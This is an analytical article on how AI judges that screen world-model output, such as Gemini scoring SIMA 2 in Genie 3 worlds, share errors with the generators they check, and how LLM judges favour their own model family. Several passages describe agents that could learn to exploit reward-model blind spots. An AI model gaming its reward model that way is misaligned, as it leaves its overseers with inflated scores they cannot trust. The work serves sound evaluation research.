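# Correlated errors between world-model generators and the AI judges that screen their output

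## Generators, judges and the errors they can share

A world model is an AI model that predicts how a scene changes over time, usually in response to actions. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the model takes an agent's current view and a candidate action and predicts the video that should follow. Given a picture of a kitchen table and the instruction to push a cup to the left, it generates video of the cup moving left. The model has learned what tends to come next from recorded video, without anyone programming the cup, the table or gravity.

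Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a prominent example. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that it can turn a text prompt into a world that a user can move through in real time for a few minutes, at 24 frames per second and 720p. Google later released *Project Genie*, a prototype for exploring such worlds, to US subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. Genie 3 computes each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest input, so small inaccuracies tend to build up. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this makes an interactive world harder to generate than a complete video.

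These worlds are attractive as training grounds because an agent, meaning a program or robot that acts towards a goal, needs a great deal of practice. Practice on real robots is slow, and hand-built simulators contain only the objects and physics that people have built into them. A world model can supply any scene that somebody can describe, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter call an "unlimited curriculum". But the agent also learns from the model's mistakes, such as water that passes through glass when a robot is practising pouring.

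For that reason, developers often use a second model to check the first model's output. The generator produces the world or video, and the judge scores it or decides whether it is acceptable. A judge is a screen if its verdict determines which generated experience goes into training.

### Why a model does the judging

In an ordinary simulator, a few lines of code can check whether a robot has put a cube in a box, because the program stores the cube's position. A generated video consists only of pixels. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of world models for robots, cites the lack of such internal spatial states as its reason for not reusing the simulator's success test on generated video. Genie 3 cannot check success either, because it simulates the results of actions without any information about the agent's goal.

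People can score the videos. *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes a Google DeepMind agent for 3D virtual worlds, used human raters on tasks for which a success test was hard to write. The raters sometimes disagreed, so the team collected five ratings per video, which cost more than automatic scoring. That cost is tolerable for an occasional evaluation but much less so for training, where every attempt needs a score. When the same agent practised in Genie 3 worlds, Gemini, also made by Google DeepMind, supplied the scores.

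The judge that replaces a human rater is usually a vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text and answers in text. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro alongside its human annotators for scale and reproducibility. Some judges grade the generated scene. In *BWM-Forge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gives scores from 0 to 100 for visual realism, physical and temporal coherence, and agreement with the task. Others grade the agent. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robots inside a video world model, and GPT-4o gives each attempt a reward of 0 or 1 after seeing every third frame.

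Grading the agent separately from the generated world is harder than it looks. If a block slides into the robot's gripper by itself, the video shows a completed task, and the agent gets a reward for the generator's mistake. The *World-Gymnast* prompt includes a note that the video may contain artifacts. Without that note, a judge might fail sound attempts because of minor flicker, but the note plausibly also makes the judge more likely to pass a real fault.

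### Defects, misses and escapes

A defect is a fault in generated output that the judge is supposed to catch, such as an object moving through a wall. A miss is a defective output that the judge passes. The miss rate is the share of defective outputs that are misses, and the escape rate is the share of all generated outputs that are misses.

If a generator makes 1,000 scenes, 100 of them defective, and the judge passes 20 of the 100, the miss rate is 20% and the escape rate is 2%. If a better generator makes only 50 defective scenes in 1,000 and the judge passes 15 of them, the miss rate rises to 30% but the escape rate falls to 1.5%. This can easily happen, because improving a generator removes the crude mistakes first and leaves the subtle ones.

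Developers can lower the miss rate by making the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026), another project that trains robots with a world model, found that its judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, was too optimistic when it answered yes or no. Fewer failures got through when the team counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. A stricter threshold generally also rejects more good attempts, so the miss rate is hard to interpret without the false rejection rate.

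### Three ways a related judge can fail

Related models share weights, a base model, training data or a maker. A judge related to the generator may miss exactly the defects that the generator makes, but a high miss rate alone does not show that this has happened. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a study of cheap models checked by other models, points out that a judge can also have a high miss rate without sharing any bias with the generator, because it approves everything or is too weak to catch subtle errors.

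If a generator produces a clip in which a glass tips over but the water stays inside, a related judge can pass it for any of three reasons. Both models may have trained on similar footage, and neither learned that the water should spill. The judge may be unable to detect the defect, perhaps because the sampled frames skip the moment or because its image encoder loses thin, transparent objects. Or the judge may have enough information to spot the problem but favor familiar-looking output, and the clip has the textures and motion typical of the judge's own model family.

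The remedies differ, so it is worth finding out which of these is at work. More frames may help a judge that cannot perceive the defect and will do nothing for one that thinks water behaves this way. Three simple probes would give different patterns of answers:

| Cause of the miss | Asked in words what happens when a full glass tips, no clip shown | Asked whether the glass in one frame still holds water | Shown the same event in another generator's style |
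|---|---|---|---|
| Same false belief | Wrong | Right | Still passes it |
| Cannot perceive the defect | Right | Wrong | Usually still passes it |
| Prefers familiar output | Right | Right | Rejects it |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table, since a model's expectations can distort its report of an image. A judge may also miss a fault it could detect because its instructions never directed it there, and this possibility has to be ruled out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of errors in written chains of reasoning, models caught 31% of omitted steps under a generic prompt and 79% under a prompt that listed the types of error. They wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains under both prompts.

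*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a clear example of shared false beliefs among text models. It tested four language models from different families on 198 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark. On six questions, all four gave the same wrong answer. The paper sets two of the six aside after inspection and traces the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had absorbed. Models with no obvious relation can therefore hold the same false belief, so using a judge from a different company does not guarantee that it won't share the generator's errors.

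In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight vision-language models answer questions about medical images from five datasets and then judge the answers. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Every model then judged wrong answers from all six, under a prompt that did not name the source. After an adjustment for lenient judges and for generators whose errors are easy to accept, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own.

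That result could come from self-preference, a shared false belief or a shared blind spot. In follow-up tests, the models answered the questions again without seeing the earlier answer, and they gave the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of the cases. Self-preference is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, since there was no answer to prefer. The tests don't separate a false belief from a blind spot, because the models were looking at the same image again.

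Swapping the image for a very similar one left 66.4% of the wrong acceptances and 70.4% of the correct ones unchanged. Many verdicts evidently did not depend on the details of the image, although the replacement may have left some answers as true as before. Finally, Jin and colleagues turned each disputed answer into one small visual question, which overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones. In at least some of the wrong acceptances it overturned, the model could apparently perceive the deciding detail once the question was narrow enough.

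It would be evidence of a preference, or something close to it, if a judge missed an error in its own text but caught the same error in text from elsewhere. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites such a result by Tsui on 14 open language models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but they caught the same errors when the text came to them as outside input, so ignorance cannot explain the gap.

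A high score from a related judge is not suspicious in itself. If a judge gives its own family's clips 80 and a rival's 70, the family's clips may just be better. Self-preference and family preference mean rating clips higher than their quality warrants, so showing either one requires a measure of quality from outside the judge, such as human ratings or the success of an agent trained on the output. Visual quality can't serve as that measure. Zhang and colleagues found that world models with strong visual scores did not necessarily help agents succeed at their tasks. A judge swayed by appearance can therefore also be wrong about what matters for training.

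Judges that don't favour their own model family can still miss most errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, used a panel of three language-model judges. Dropping the judge from the same family as the model under evaluation changed scores by at most 0.006, no more than dropping one of the others. Yet each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps, except in responses from one model, Llama 3.1 70B.

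### The escape-rate formula

Shared errors matter for training because of how they add up, and there is a short formula for this. Sort the requests to the generator into types, and call a type x. Let d(x) be the chance that the generator produces a defect on a request of type x, and m(x) the chance that the judge passes that defect. If the two are independent within each type, the chance that a request of type x ends in an escape is d(x) × m(x). Averaging this product over all requests gives the escape rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so:

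escape rate = mean(d) × mean(m) + covariance(d, m)

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive here if the judge tends to be weak on the same types of request as the generator.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved the equivalent result for two methods of finding bugs. The probability that both methods miss a randomly chosen bug is higher than the product of their average miss rates exactly when their miss rates have positive covariance across bugs. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the same formula for cancer screening, where a human reader and a computer tool examine the same X-ray films. Experience with software written by separate teams suggests that the covariance is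 seldom zero, because some inputs are hard for every team.

In a hypothetical case, 90% of requests are for ordinary scenes and 10% involve liquids, which both the generator and the judge handle badly.

| Type of request | Share of requests | d: chance of a defect | m: chance the judge passes it | Defects per 1,000 requests | Escapes per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 90% | 5% | 10% | 45 | 4.5 |
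| Liquids | 10% | 50% | 70% | 50 | 35 |
| All requests | 100% | 9.5% (mean) | 16% (mean) | 95 | 39.5 |

The true escape rate is 3.95%. Multiplying the mean defect rate of 9.5% by the mean miss rate of 16% gives only 1.52%, and the difference of 2.43 percentage points is the covariance between the two rates. The judge misses 42% of this generator's defects (39.5 out of 95). It would miss 16% on a test set whose defects were spread over the types in the same proportions as the requests, with nine ordinary ones for every liquid one. Its miss rate is higher here because more than half of this generator's defects are in liquids, where the judge is at its worst.

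The escapes are also concentrated in liquid scenes. If the judge passes every sound scene, an agent training on the screened output gets 85 liquid scenes per 1,000 requests, and 35 of them, about 41%, are defective. Among ordinary scenes the figure is about half a percent. The overall escape rate of 4% therefore greatly understates how much of the agent's training material on liquids is defective.

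The covariance can also be negative. A judge with the same mean miss rate of 16% might pass 10% of liquid defects and about 16.7% of ordinary ones. The escape rate then drops to 1.25%, which is lower than independence would give and a third of the other judge's rate for this generator. Littlewood and colleagues saw negative covariance as the reason to combine methods that target different kinds of fault.

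Asking the same judge twice helps less if its verdicts are correlated. In the example, requiring two favourable verdicts would give an escape rate of 0.24% if the verdicts were independent across all defects. The actual rate is about 2.5%, because the judge passes 49% of the liquid defects both times, even when its two verdicts are independent within each type. Han analyses longer chains of checks, in theory and on synthetic data. With a judge that passes 30% of errors on average and a correlation of 0.3 between its verdicts, 4.7% of the answers accepted after five checks are wrong, compared with about 0.2% if the verdicts were independent. Repeated checks cannot remove any errors that the judge always passes.

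Independence within each type may not hold when the generator and judge are related. It holds trivially if m(x) is measured on this generator's own defects. In practice, developers may measure m(x) on defects of the same type from elsewhere, in which case the formula assumes that the judge is no worse on this generator's liquid defects than on others. A judge that shares a base model with the generator could well be worse. If it passed 90% of them instead of 70%, the escape rate in the example would be 4.95%. Strigini and colleagues doubted that even a human reader and a separate computer tool met the independence condition, and a judge that works directly on the generator's output is less likely to meet it than that reader.

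In *OSCAR* (2026), a world model for robots, GPT-5 decides whether a generated attempt succeeded. The team checked GPT-5 against human labels on 100 real robot videos, and it agreed with people on 78. It passed about 10% of the real failures and rejected about a third of the real successes. The check is useful and shows that GPT-5 leans towards strictness. But a real camera never records a cup melting into a table, so the 10% rate does not carry over to generated video. Error rates measured on another generator's clips don't carry over either, even if the judge is unrelated to both generators, because the other generator has its own weak spots. Han reaches the same conclusion from the theory, that a judge should be measured on the errors of the generator it will check.

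In the example, that means having people label this generator's scenes, including those the judge passed, because those contain all the defects it missed. With a random sample, they would have to label about 3,000 scenes to find 150 liquid defects. If they deliberately sampled liquid scenes, they would need only 300, and could then weight the results by the true share of each scene type.

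## Gemini as judge of an agent trained in Genie 3 worlds

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent, fine-tuned from a Gemini model, that plays 3D video games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. In a later stage of training, other Gemini models set its tasks and score its attempts. When that stage moves from an ordinary game into Genie 3, the agent, the judge and the world all come from one company, and the published gains are measured only by the judge's scores.

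### How the self-improvement loop works

The agent starts as Gemini Flash-Lite, which is generally less capable than Gemini Pro but fast enough to act in real time. According to *SIMA 2*, the team first trained it on recordings of people playing games, mixed with ordinary Gemini training data, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could verify. For a small set of recordings, Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue for the agent to learn to produce. Without game training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in these games, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. A model that plays badly may still judge another agent's play well, and the loop depends on this.

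In the self-improvement stage, the agent practises without human demonstrations or hand-written tests. Each round has four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the world and proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there.
2. The agent attempts the task, and the attempt becomes a video.
3. A separate Gemini model, the reward model, scores the video from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it, and a score of 50 or more counts as success.
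4. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts and starts again with the improved agent.

The team does not name the Gemini versions that act as task setter and reward model. It also does not say whether training drops the low-scoring attempts or gives them less weight.

The task setter can use the agent's latest scores to choose tasks that exercise its weak skills, so a scoring error also affects what the agent practises. If the reward model wrongly passes attempts to put out a campfire, that skill looks mastered and the task setter moves on to other skills.

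The team adjusted the rubric prompt until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of attempts, for which people had picked the better of two videos. These preferences show which video should score higher, but not what score counts as success. If people prefer a video in which the agent reaches a shelter to one in which it stops halfway, scores of 80 and 60 agree with that preference, and so do 45 and 20, but the first pair gives two successes and the second gives none. People had also given yes-or-no verdicts on some game recordings, which could have been used to set the threshold, but the team mentions only preference pairs when it explains the rubric. The human comparisons it describes were of game footage, so the calibration probably included no Genie video.

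### The gains in Genie 3

The team trained the agent in urban Genie 3 worlds and held out natural landscapes for testing. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. After self-improvement, the agent's scores rose on nearly all urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. The improved agent also beat the original on most tasks in natural worlds, such as walking to a red mushroom. The team presents this as a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

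The importance of a 25-point gain depends on the starting score. A rise from 30 to 55 turns a failure into a success, while a rise from 60 to 85 makes an existing success more convincing. Since the rubric also gives points for directness, an agent that stopped wandering would score higher without completing any more tasks.

The larger difficulty is that the reward model used to train the agent also scored it before and after training. The natural worlds test whether the agent had just memorized city streets, but not whether it had learned to exploit the reward model's errors, because the same model scores both sets of worlds. For example, if the reward model tends to pass any video that ends with a red object filling the frame, an agent that learns this will walk up to red objects in a forest as readily as in a street, and its scores will rise in both.

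Some of the improvement is very likely real. Navigation is among the easier skills to judge from video, because the last few frames usually show whether the agent is standing next to the mushroom. But the size of the improvement is unknown, because *SIMA 2* reports no human ratings of the Genie 3 attempts and no results from a programmed test. Its appendix contains a list of skill categories, two demonstrations in which Gemini Pro directs the agent, and further material from the game ASKA. The original agent has no human-rated baseline in Genie worlds either, since the team assessed it there only qualitatively.

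A programmed test would have been hard to write. For commercial games, the team mostly relied on software that reads on-screen text, such as a message that the player has picked up wood. A Genie world has no game menus, and Jackson reports in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* that Genie 3 cannot render legible text unless the prompt spells it out. There is also no internal state for a program to check, so the remaining option is human raters. At the five ratings per video the team collected for other games, 200 Genie attempts would take 1,000 ratings.

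### A check from outside the loop in ASKA

The team ran the same loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had kept out of the agent's earlier training. One experiment used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop's menu, and Gemini again did the scoring. The original agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

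That comparison with people probably favours the agent. Training had pushed it towards this rubric, which rewards direct action, while the human players presumably had no reason to avoid a detour.

In the other ASKA experiment, the task setter chose tasks that focused on skills a player needs to advance. Members of the team then tested the trained agent by giving it instructions that led it through the game's technology tree, the order in which a player unlocks tools and buildings. The agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

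This is much better evidence than the scores, because ASKA's code determines whether a shelter exists. The player must have the materials and go through the right menus, regardless of how Gemini would have scored the video. So Gemini's scores were accurate enough to teach the agent something useful. They could still have been wrong quite often, since an agent can learn from noisy scores if most of them are right. The team also doesn't report how many times it ran the test, and good instructions from a person can help an agent succeed.

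The team apparently did not check Gemini's scores in ASKA against the automatic tests it had written for the game, which are based on on-screen text. It reports test results for SIMA 1 and the original SIMA 2, but not for the self-improved agent. Even for a subset of the tasks, the tests would have shown how often a Gemini score above 50 meant that the agent had really succeeded.

The shelter result also transfers only partly to Genie 3. ASKA runs on a conventional game engine, so a hut stays in place when the player looks away. Genie 3 may not keep the hut in place, and a judge has to deal with that.

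### Faulty worlds and the reward model

Gemini scores the agent in this loop but does not screen the worlds. The rubric, as the team describes it, has no item for whether the world behaved sensibly, and the team mentions no other step that removes faulty worlds. A defect in a world therefore gets into the training data unless it spoils the agent's attempt.

For navigation, the worrying defects are objects that move or vanish. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*, Genie 3 takes up to a minute of earlier detail into account when it generates a frame. An agent that passes a fountain, walks on for longer than that and turns back may find a bench there instead. If the task was to find a bench, the attempt gets a high score. After enough of these attempts, the agent could learn to turn around to make things appear instead of remembering where they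 were, which would fail in ASKA or in a real building.

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for Gemini as a judge of Genie output. *SIMA 2* does not report how often the reward model agrees with people, on either game footage or generated worlds. Outsiders would struggle to measure this agreement, because the paper omits the rubric prompt and Google DeepMind has given only a small group of academics and game developers early access to the agent. Other teams have measured error rates for multimodal judges, but on video from other generators, so those rates don't apply to Genie's.

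### What Gemini and Genie 3 share

The best-documented relation in the loop is between the agent and its judge. The agent is a fine-tuned Gemini model that learned part of its reasoning from text written by Gemini Pro. If Gemini models tend to mistake a certain red flower for a mushroom, the task setter may ask for the mushroom, the agent may walk to the flower, and the reward model may award 90 points. No model in the loop would detect the mistake, and the reward would strengthen the agent's tendency to confuse the two.

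Much less is public about Genie 3. Google makes both it and Gemini, but that alone is little evidence of whether the two make the same mistakes. Google usually publishes a model card, a short document on how it trained and tested a model. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's index of these documents, *Model cards*, listed several dozen, but none for any Genie or SIMA model. Google has not disclosed what footage Genie 3 trained on, who or what described that footage in words, or whether any part of the network came from another Google model.

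More is known about Veo, Google's line of video generators. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) says that "multiple Gemini models" wrote the captions for the video and audio that Veo 3 trained on, and its *Veo 2 Model Card* says the same of Veo 2. Veo 3.1 Lite, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in April, is based on Veo 3. A Gemini model that judges a Veo clip is therefore judging the output of a generator that learned to link words and images partly from Gemini's captions.

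It is uncertain whether this holds for Genie 3. The Decoder reports that Genie 3 builds on Veo 2 and Veo 3 as well as on the earlier Genie models. That could mean the models share weights or training data, or only that Google applied what it had learned. Google may well have used Gemini captions for Genie 3, since it had them for Veo, but it hasn't confirmed this.

### How captions pass on a mistake

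A text-to-video model learns what "pours water into a cup" looks like from all the training clips captioned that way, including any captioned wrongly. Random caption mistakes make the generator a little less reliable, and a judge can catch the resulting errors. Systematic mistakes are worse when the captioner and the judge are related, because the generator then learns the errors that the judge can't detect.

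A hypothetical captioner labels 1,000 clips of people pouring water. In 800 of them the water goes into the cup, and the caption is "pours water into a cup". In 100 it lands on the table, and the caption describes the spill. In the remaining 100 it runs down the outside of the cup, but the captioner misses this and gives them the same caption as the first 800. Of the 900 clips the generator receives with that caption, 100, or about 11%, show the water running down the outside.

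If the generator reproduces this mixture, about 11% of the videos it makes from the prompt will have the same fault. A judge with the captioner's blind spot passes all of them, so the escape rate is also 11%. On a general test with equal numbers of both kinds of failure, this judge would catch the spills and miss the rest, for a miss rate of 50%. Multiplying that rate by the generator's defect rate would give an expected escape rate of about 5.6%, half the true figure. The estimate is too low because the generator's training videos for this prompt include only the failures that the captioner missed, and the judge misses those too.

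Captions mainly pass on mistakes about which words fit which images, which limits the damage they can do. The motion comes from the recordings, so a captioner's error about how water falls does not change the footage. For Veo 3, Google also used several Gemini models and captions at different levels of detail, which should dilute the quirks of any one captioner but not a weakness they all share.

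A related model could have influenced the selection of Veo 3's training videos as well as their captions. Google filtered the videos for quality, and the card does not identify the tool it used. If a model like the later judge did the filtering, it could have kept footage with faults that it cannot detect.

Google's newer Gemini Omni models generate video. Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card, *Gemini Omni Flash*, states that the training video was captioned and that Google used synthetic captioning, but it doesn't name the captioning model. It describes Omni Flash as a combination of Gemini's intelligence with Google's generative media models. A Gemini judge and an Omni generator therefore belong to the same model family by Google's naming, whatever the source of the captions.

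### Gemini inside Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on October 27, 2026, as a research preview for trusted testers. The company is much more open about the new model's relation to Gemini than it was with Genie 3. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model "incorporates and builds on capabilities from the Gemini family". Gemini Omni keeps the world's appearance and behaviour realistic, and reasoning by other Gemini models helps keep the simulation coherent.

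Gemini 3.8 Flash also acts as a judge while the world is running. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), it can watch the scene, break a task into steps, check whether each step has been completed correctly, and revise the plan if something has changed. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Gemini "monitors and steers the scene" between a user's inputs. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's frontier model, planned a task, and Genie 4 received the steps as text captions while it generated the simulation.

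With this design, a judge's error can cause a defect as well as let one through. For example, a plan might be to unscrew a jar and pour out the contents. If Gemini wrongly marks the lid as off, it tells Genie 4 to pour, and the generator may well show liquid leaving a closed jar.

Google DeepMind mentions SIMA as an agent that could learn new skills in Genie 4 worlds, but it has not reported any such training. If it repeats the SIMA 2 loop there, a Gemini reward model will score attempts in worlds that another Gemini model has already corrected. The corrections should help the agent by reducing the number of faults, but the company acknowledges that objects and visual details can still shift over time, especially in long sessions or after several complex edits. The remaining faults will tend to be ones that Gemini models can't detect, so the reward model is likely to miss a larger share of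 them than it would of the faults in an uncorrected world.

The public record on the three generators looks like this:

| Generator | Documented link to Gemini | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | Same maker; Gemini models wrote the training captions | Which Gemini models; what filtered the videos for quality |
| Genie 3 | Same maker | Training footage, source of captions, any shared weights |
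| Genie 4 | Same maker; builds on the Gemini family; Gemini models plan and check events | Training footage, source of captions, which weights it shares, if any |

The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* quotes Google DeepMind's view that bringing Genie and Gemini closer together is an early step towards "hybrid world models", which combine language models with pixel-level simulation. Closer integration may improve the worlds, but it also makes Gemini a less independent judge of them with each generation.

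### The Cosmos critic

NVIDIA offers a similar pairing in Cosmos, its set of world models for robots and vehicles, and there the judge's origin is public. Cosmos-Reason1, which NVIDIA released in 2025, is a vision-language model with extra training in physical reasoning. NVIDIA's code for the video generator Cosmos-Predict2 included an option to make several videos from one prompt and have Cosmos-Reason1 score them for physical accuracy, so the user could keep the best one. Unlike the SIMA 2 reward model, Cosmos-Reason1 grades the generated world itself.

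The 7-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason1 is a further-trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. So although the critic and the generator share a brand, the critic's basic visual errors may have more in common with those of Alibaba's models than with those of NVIDIA's generator. A developer who chose Qwen2.5-VL for a second opinion because it comes from another company would be checking the critic against its own base model.

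NVIDIA's next generator, Cosmos-Predict2.5, uses Cosmos-Reason1 to turn the user's prompt into the internal representation that guides the video. If Cosmos-Reason1 also judged the result, the same network would interpret the prompt during both generation and judging. If it misread "place the cup behind the plate" as beside the plate, the generator would work from that misreading, and the critic could well approve a video that showed the cup beside the plate.

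## Language-model judges that prefer their own and related models' text

A judge's preference for output like its own is easiest to study in text, because several language models can answer the same question, each can grade all the answers, and people can check a sample at modest cost. Researchers have run many versions of this experiment since 2024. Most find that judges rate their own text, or text from their model family, higher than other judges do. The size of the effect varies widely, and researchers still dispute its cause.

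Each version also needs some way to allow for real differences in quality, and its result is only as good as that allowance.

### Recognition and preference in news summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether a judge prefers its own text because it recognizes it. The team had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model was then shown its own summary of an article alongside one by another model or a person, both unlabelled. The team asked it which summary was better, to measure self-preference, and which it had written, to measure self-recognition. Because judges often prefer whichever text comes first, the team asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

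GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. Self-recognition also depended on having two texts to compare. When GPT-4 judged a single summary, its average confidence that it was the author was about 4% for its own summaries and about 20% for Llama 2's.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. To see whether quality justified the preferences between models, the team hired 20 people to compare the models' summaries. These people chose GPT-4's over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%. GPT-4's ranking matched theirs, but it favoured itself by a much wider margin. This check compares only overall win rates, so it does not show whether GPT-4 was right about each pair. Llama 2's preferences are less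 informative, because 89% of them flipped when the two summaries swapped places.

The team then varied self-recognition directly by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to identify which were their own. Accuracy rose above 90%. For comparison, they trained other versions to judge a summary's length, vowel count or readability, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. Across all these versions, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. The effects of training on one set of articles also carried over to the other.

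Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes preference, though they acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it. They ruled out the alternative that the extra training had improved the summaries and so raised their ratings, because judges on average slightly preferred the summaries the models had written before the training.

The causal claim remains open for other reasons. The comparison versions, which had not been trained to recognize anything, fell on the same line, as one would expect if a third factor drove both scores. The two questions also have the same form, so a model that has learned to pick a certain kind of text when asked "which is yours?" might well repeat that choice when asked "which is better?"

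Results for individual pairs of summaries are also mixed. In GPT-3.5, the correlation between recognizing a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 after the full training on one of the two datasets, but in Llama 2 it fell from 0.73 to 0.58. If recognition caused the preference, one would expect the correlation to rise in both models.

The team also labeled the summaries with their sources' names, sometimes swapped. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the names made no clear difference for them on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either. Names can evidently sway some judges, but this does not show that those judges identify the author of an unlabeled summary.

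### The likelihood explanation

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed a simpler explanation that does not require the judge to recognize its own text. According to the summary of their work in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 showed significant self-preference, and judges tended to rate low-perplexity text more highly than people did.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on what came before. The perplexity is 2 if every token gets a probability of one half, and 4 if every token gets one quarter. A model writes by choosing mostly probable tokens, so its own text is usually unsurprising to it. A judge that treats unsurprising text as good text will therefore favour its own text.

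The two accounts make different predictions about text from related models. If a judge favours text because it identifies that text as its own, its preference for a sibling model's text should be weak or absent, unless it misidentifies the text as its own. If a judge favours text to which it assigns high probability, the preference should extend to any equally probable text, whichever model or person wrote it. Text from sibling models trained on similar data should then benefit most.

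The likelihood account applies only partly to video. A typical vision-language model processes images with an encoder and never assigns a probability to the pixels, so it has no likelihood for a generated clip. Likelihood could still affect its verdict on captions, plans or written reasoning that come with the clip. It could also affect the verdict on the image itself if one network both generates images and judges them.

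### Family preference among four model families

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of the likelihood account so far. The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts, which made six pairs per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

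If the two orders gave different winners, the team recorded a tie. They then calculated each judge's support for each family, the share of comparisons that the family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win. Support of 0.5 means the family won as often as it lost.

Awuni and colleagues measure a judge's preference for its own model family by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers was 0.620, while the other three judges' support for them averaged 0.544, so the Qwen judge's family preference is 0.076. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its average support for the other models' answers, 0.460, gives a larger gap, but most of that gap reflects the quality of Qwen's answers, which the other judges also liked.

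| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference | Score from the obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | -0.004 |

The Yi judge favours its own family as much as the Qwen judge does, but its scores alone don't show this, because it supported Yi's answers slightly less than it supported the others. The preference shows up in comparison with the other judges, which rated Yi's answers considerably lower. Across the four families, the average preference is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4).

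Holding the answers fixed removes any difference in average quality between the families, but a Qwen judge might still be better than the others at spotting real merit in Qwen's answers. To test this, two researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched with the judges' verdicts. Adding the human verdicts to a regression changed the coefficient for shared family from 0.370 to 0.382, so human opinion explained none of the preference. The control is noisy, though, because the two researchers agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled.

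Awuni and colleagues say that no judge scored its own answers, so any preference must be for a related model's text, but it is not clear that this held in every run. They used a larger and a smaller model from each family. The larger models were the judges for the main result, and the smaller ones judged some of the same answers in a repeat. They don't say which size wrote the answers. If either did, those models judged their own work in one of the runs. The effect is about the same in both runs, at 6.7 and 6.6 points, and at least one of those figures should be free of self-judging.

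The direction of the result is more certain than its size. All 72 variants of the analysis gave a positive preference, but they ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and leaving out the Qwen judge cut the main figure from 6.7 to 3.7. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and in 78.8% for Gemma. These cases count as ties and add nothing to the measured preference, so the 6.7 points may understate the preference when a judge's verdict doesn't depend on order. Among pairs with the same winner in both orders, the figure was 21.1 points. However, that subset contains far more Qwen verdicts than Gemma verdicts, so it is not a corrected version of the main result.

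Preferences of this size change outcomes. In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different result from a panel with one judge from each family.

### How much of the preference likelihood accounts for

Awuni and colleagues also recorded the probability that the judge's own model assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. Answers from the judge's family were much more predictable, with an average log-probability of -0.69 per token, compared with -1.38 for other answers. A typical token therefore had a probability of about 50% in answers from the judge's family and about 25% in the others, or a perplexity of about 2 versus 4.

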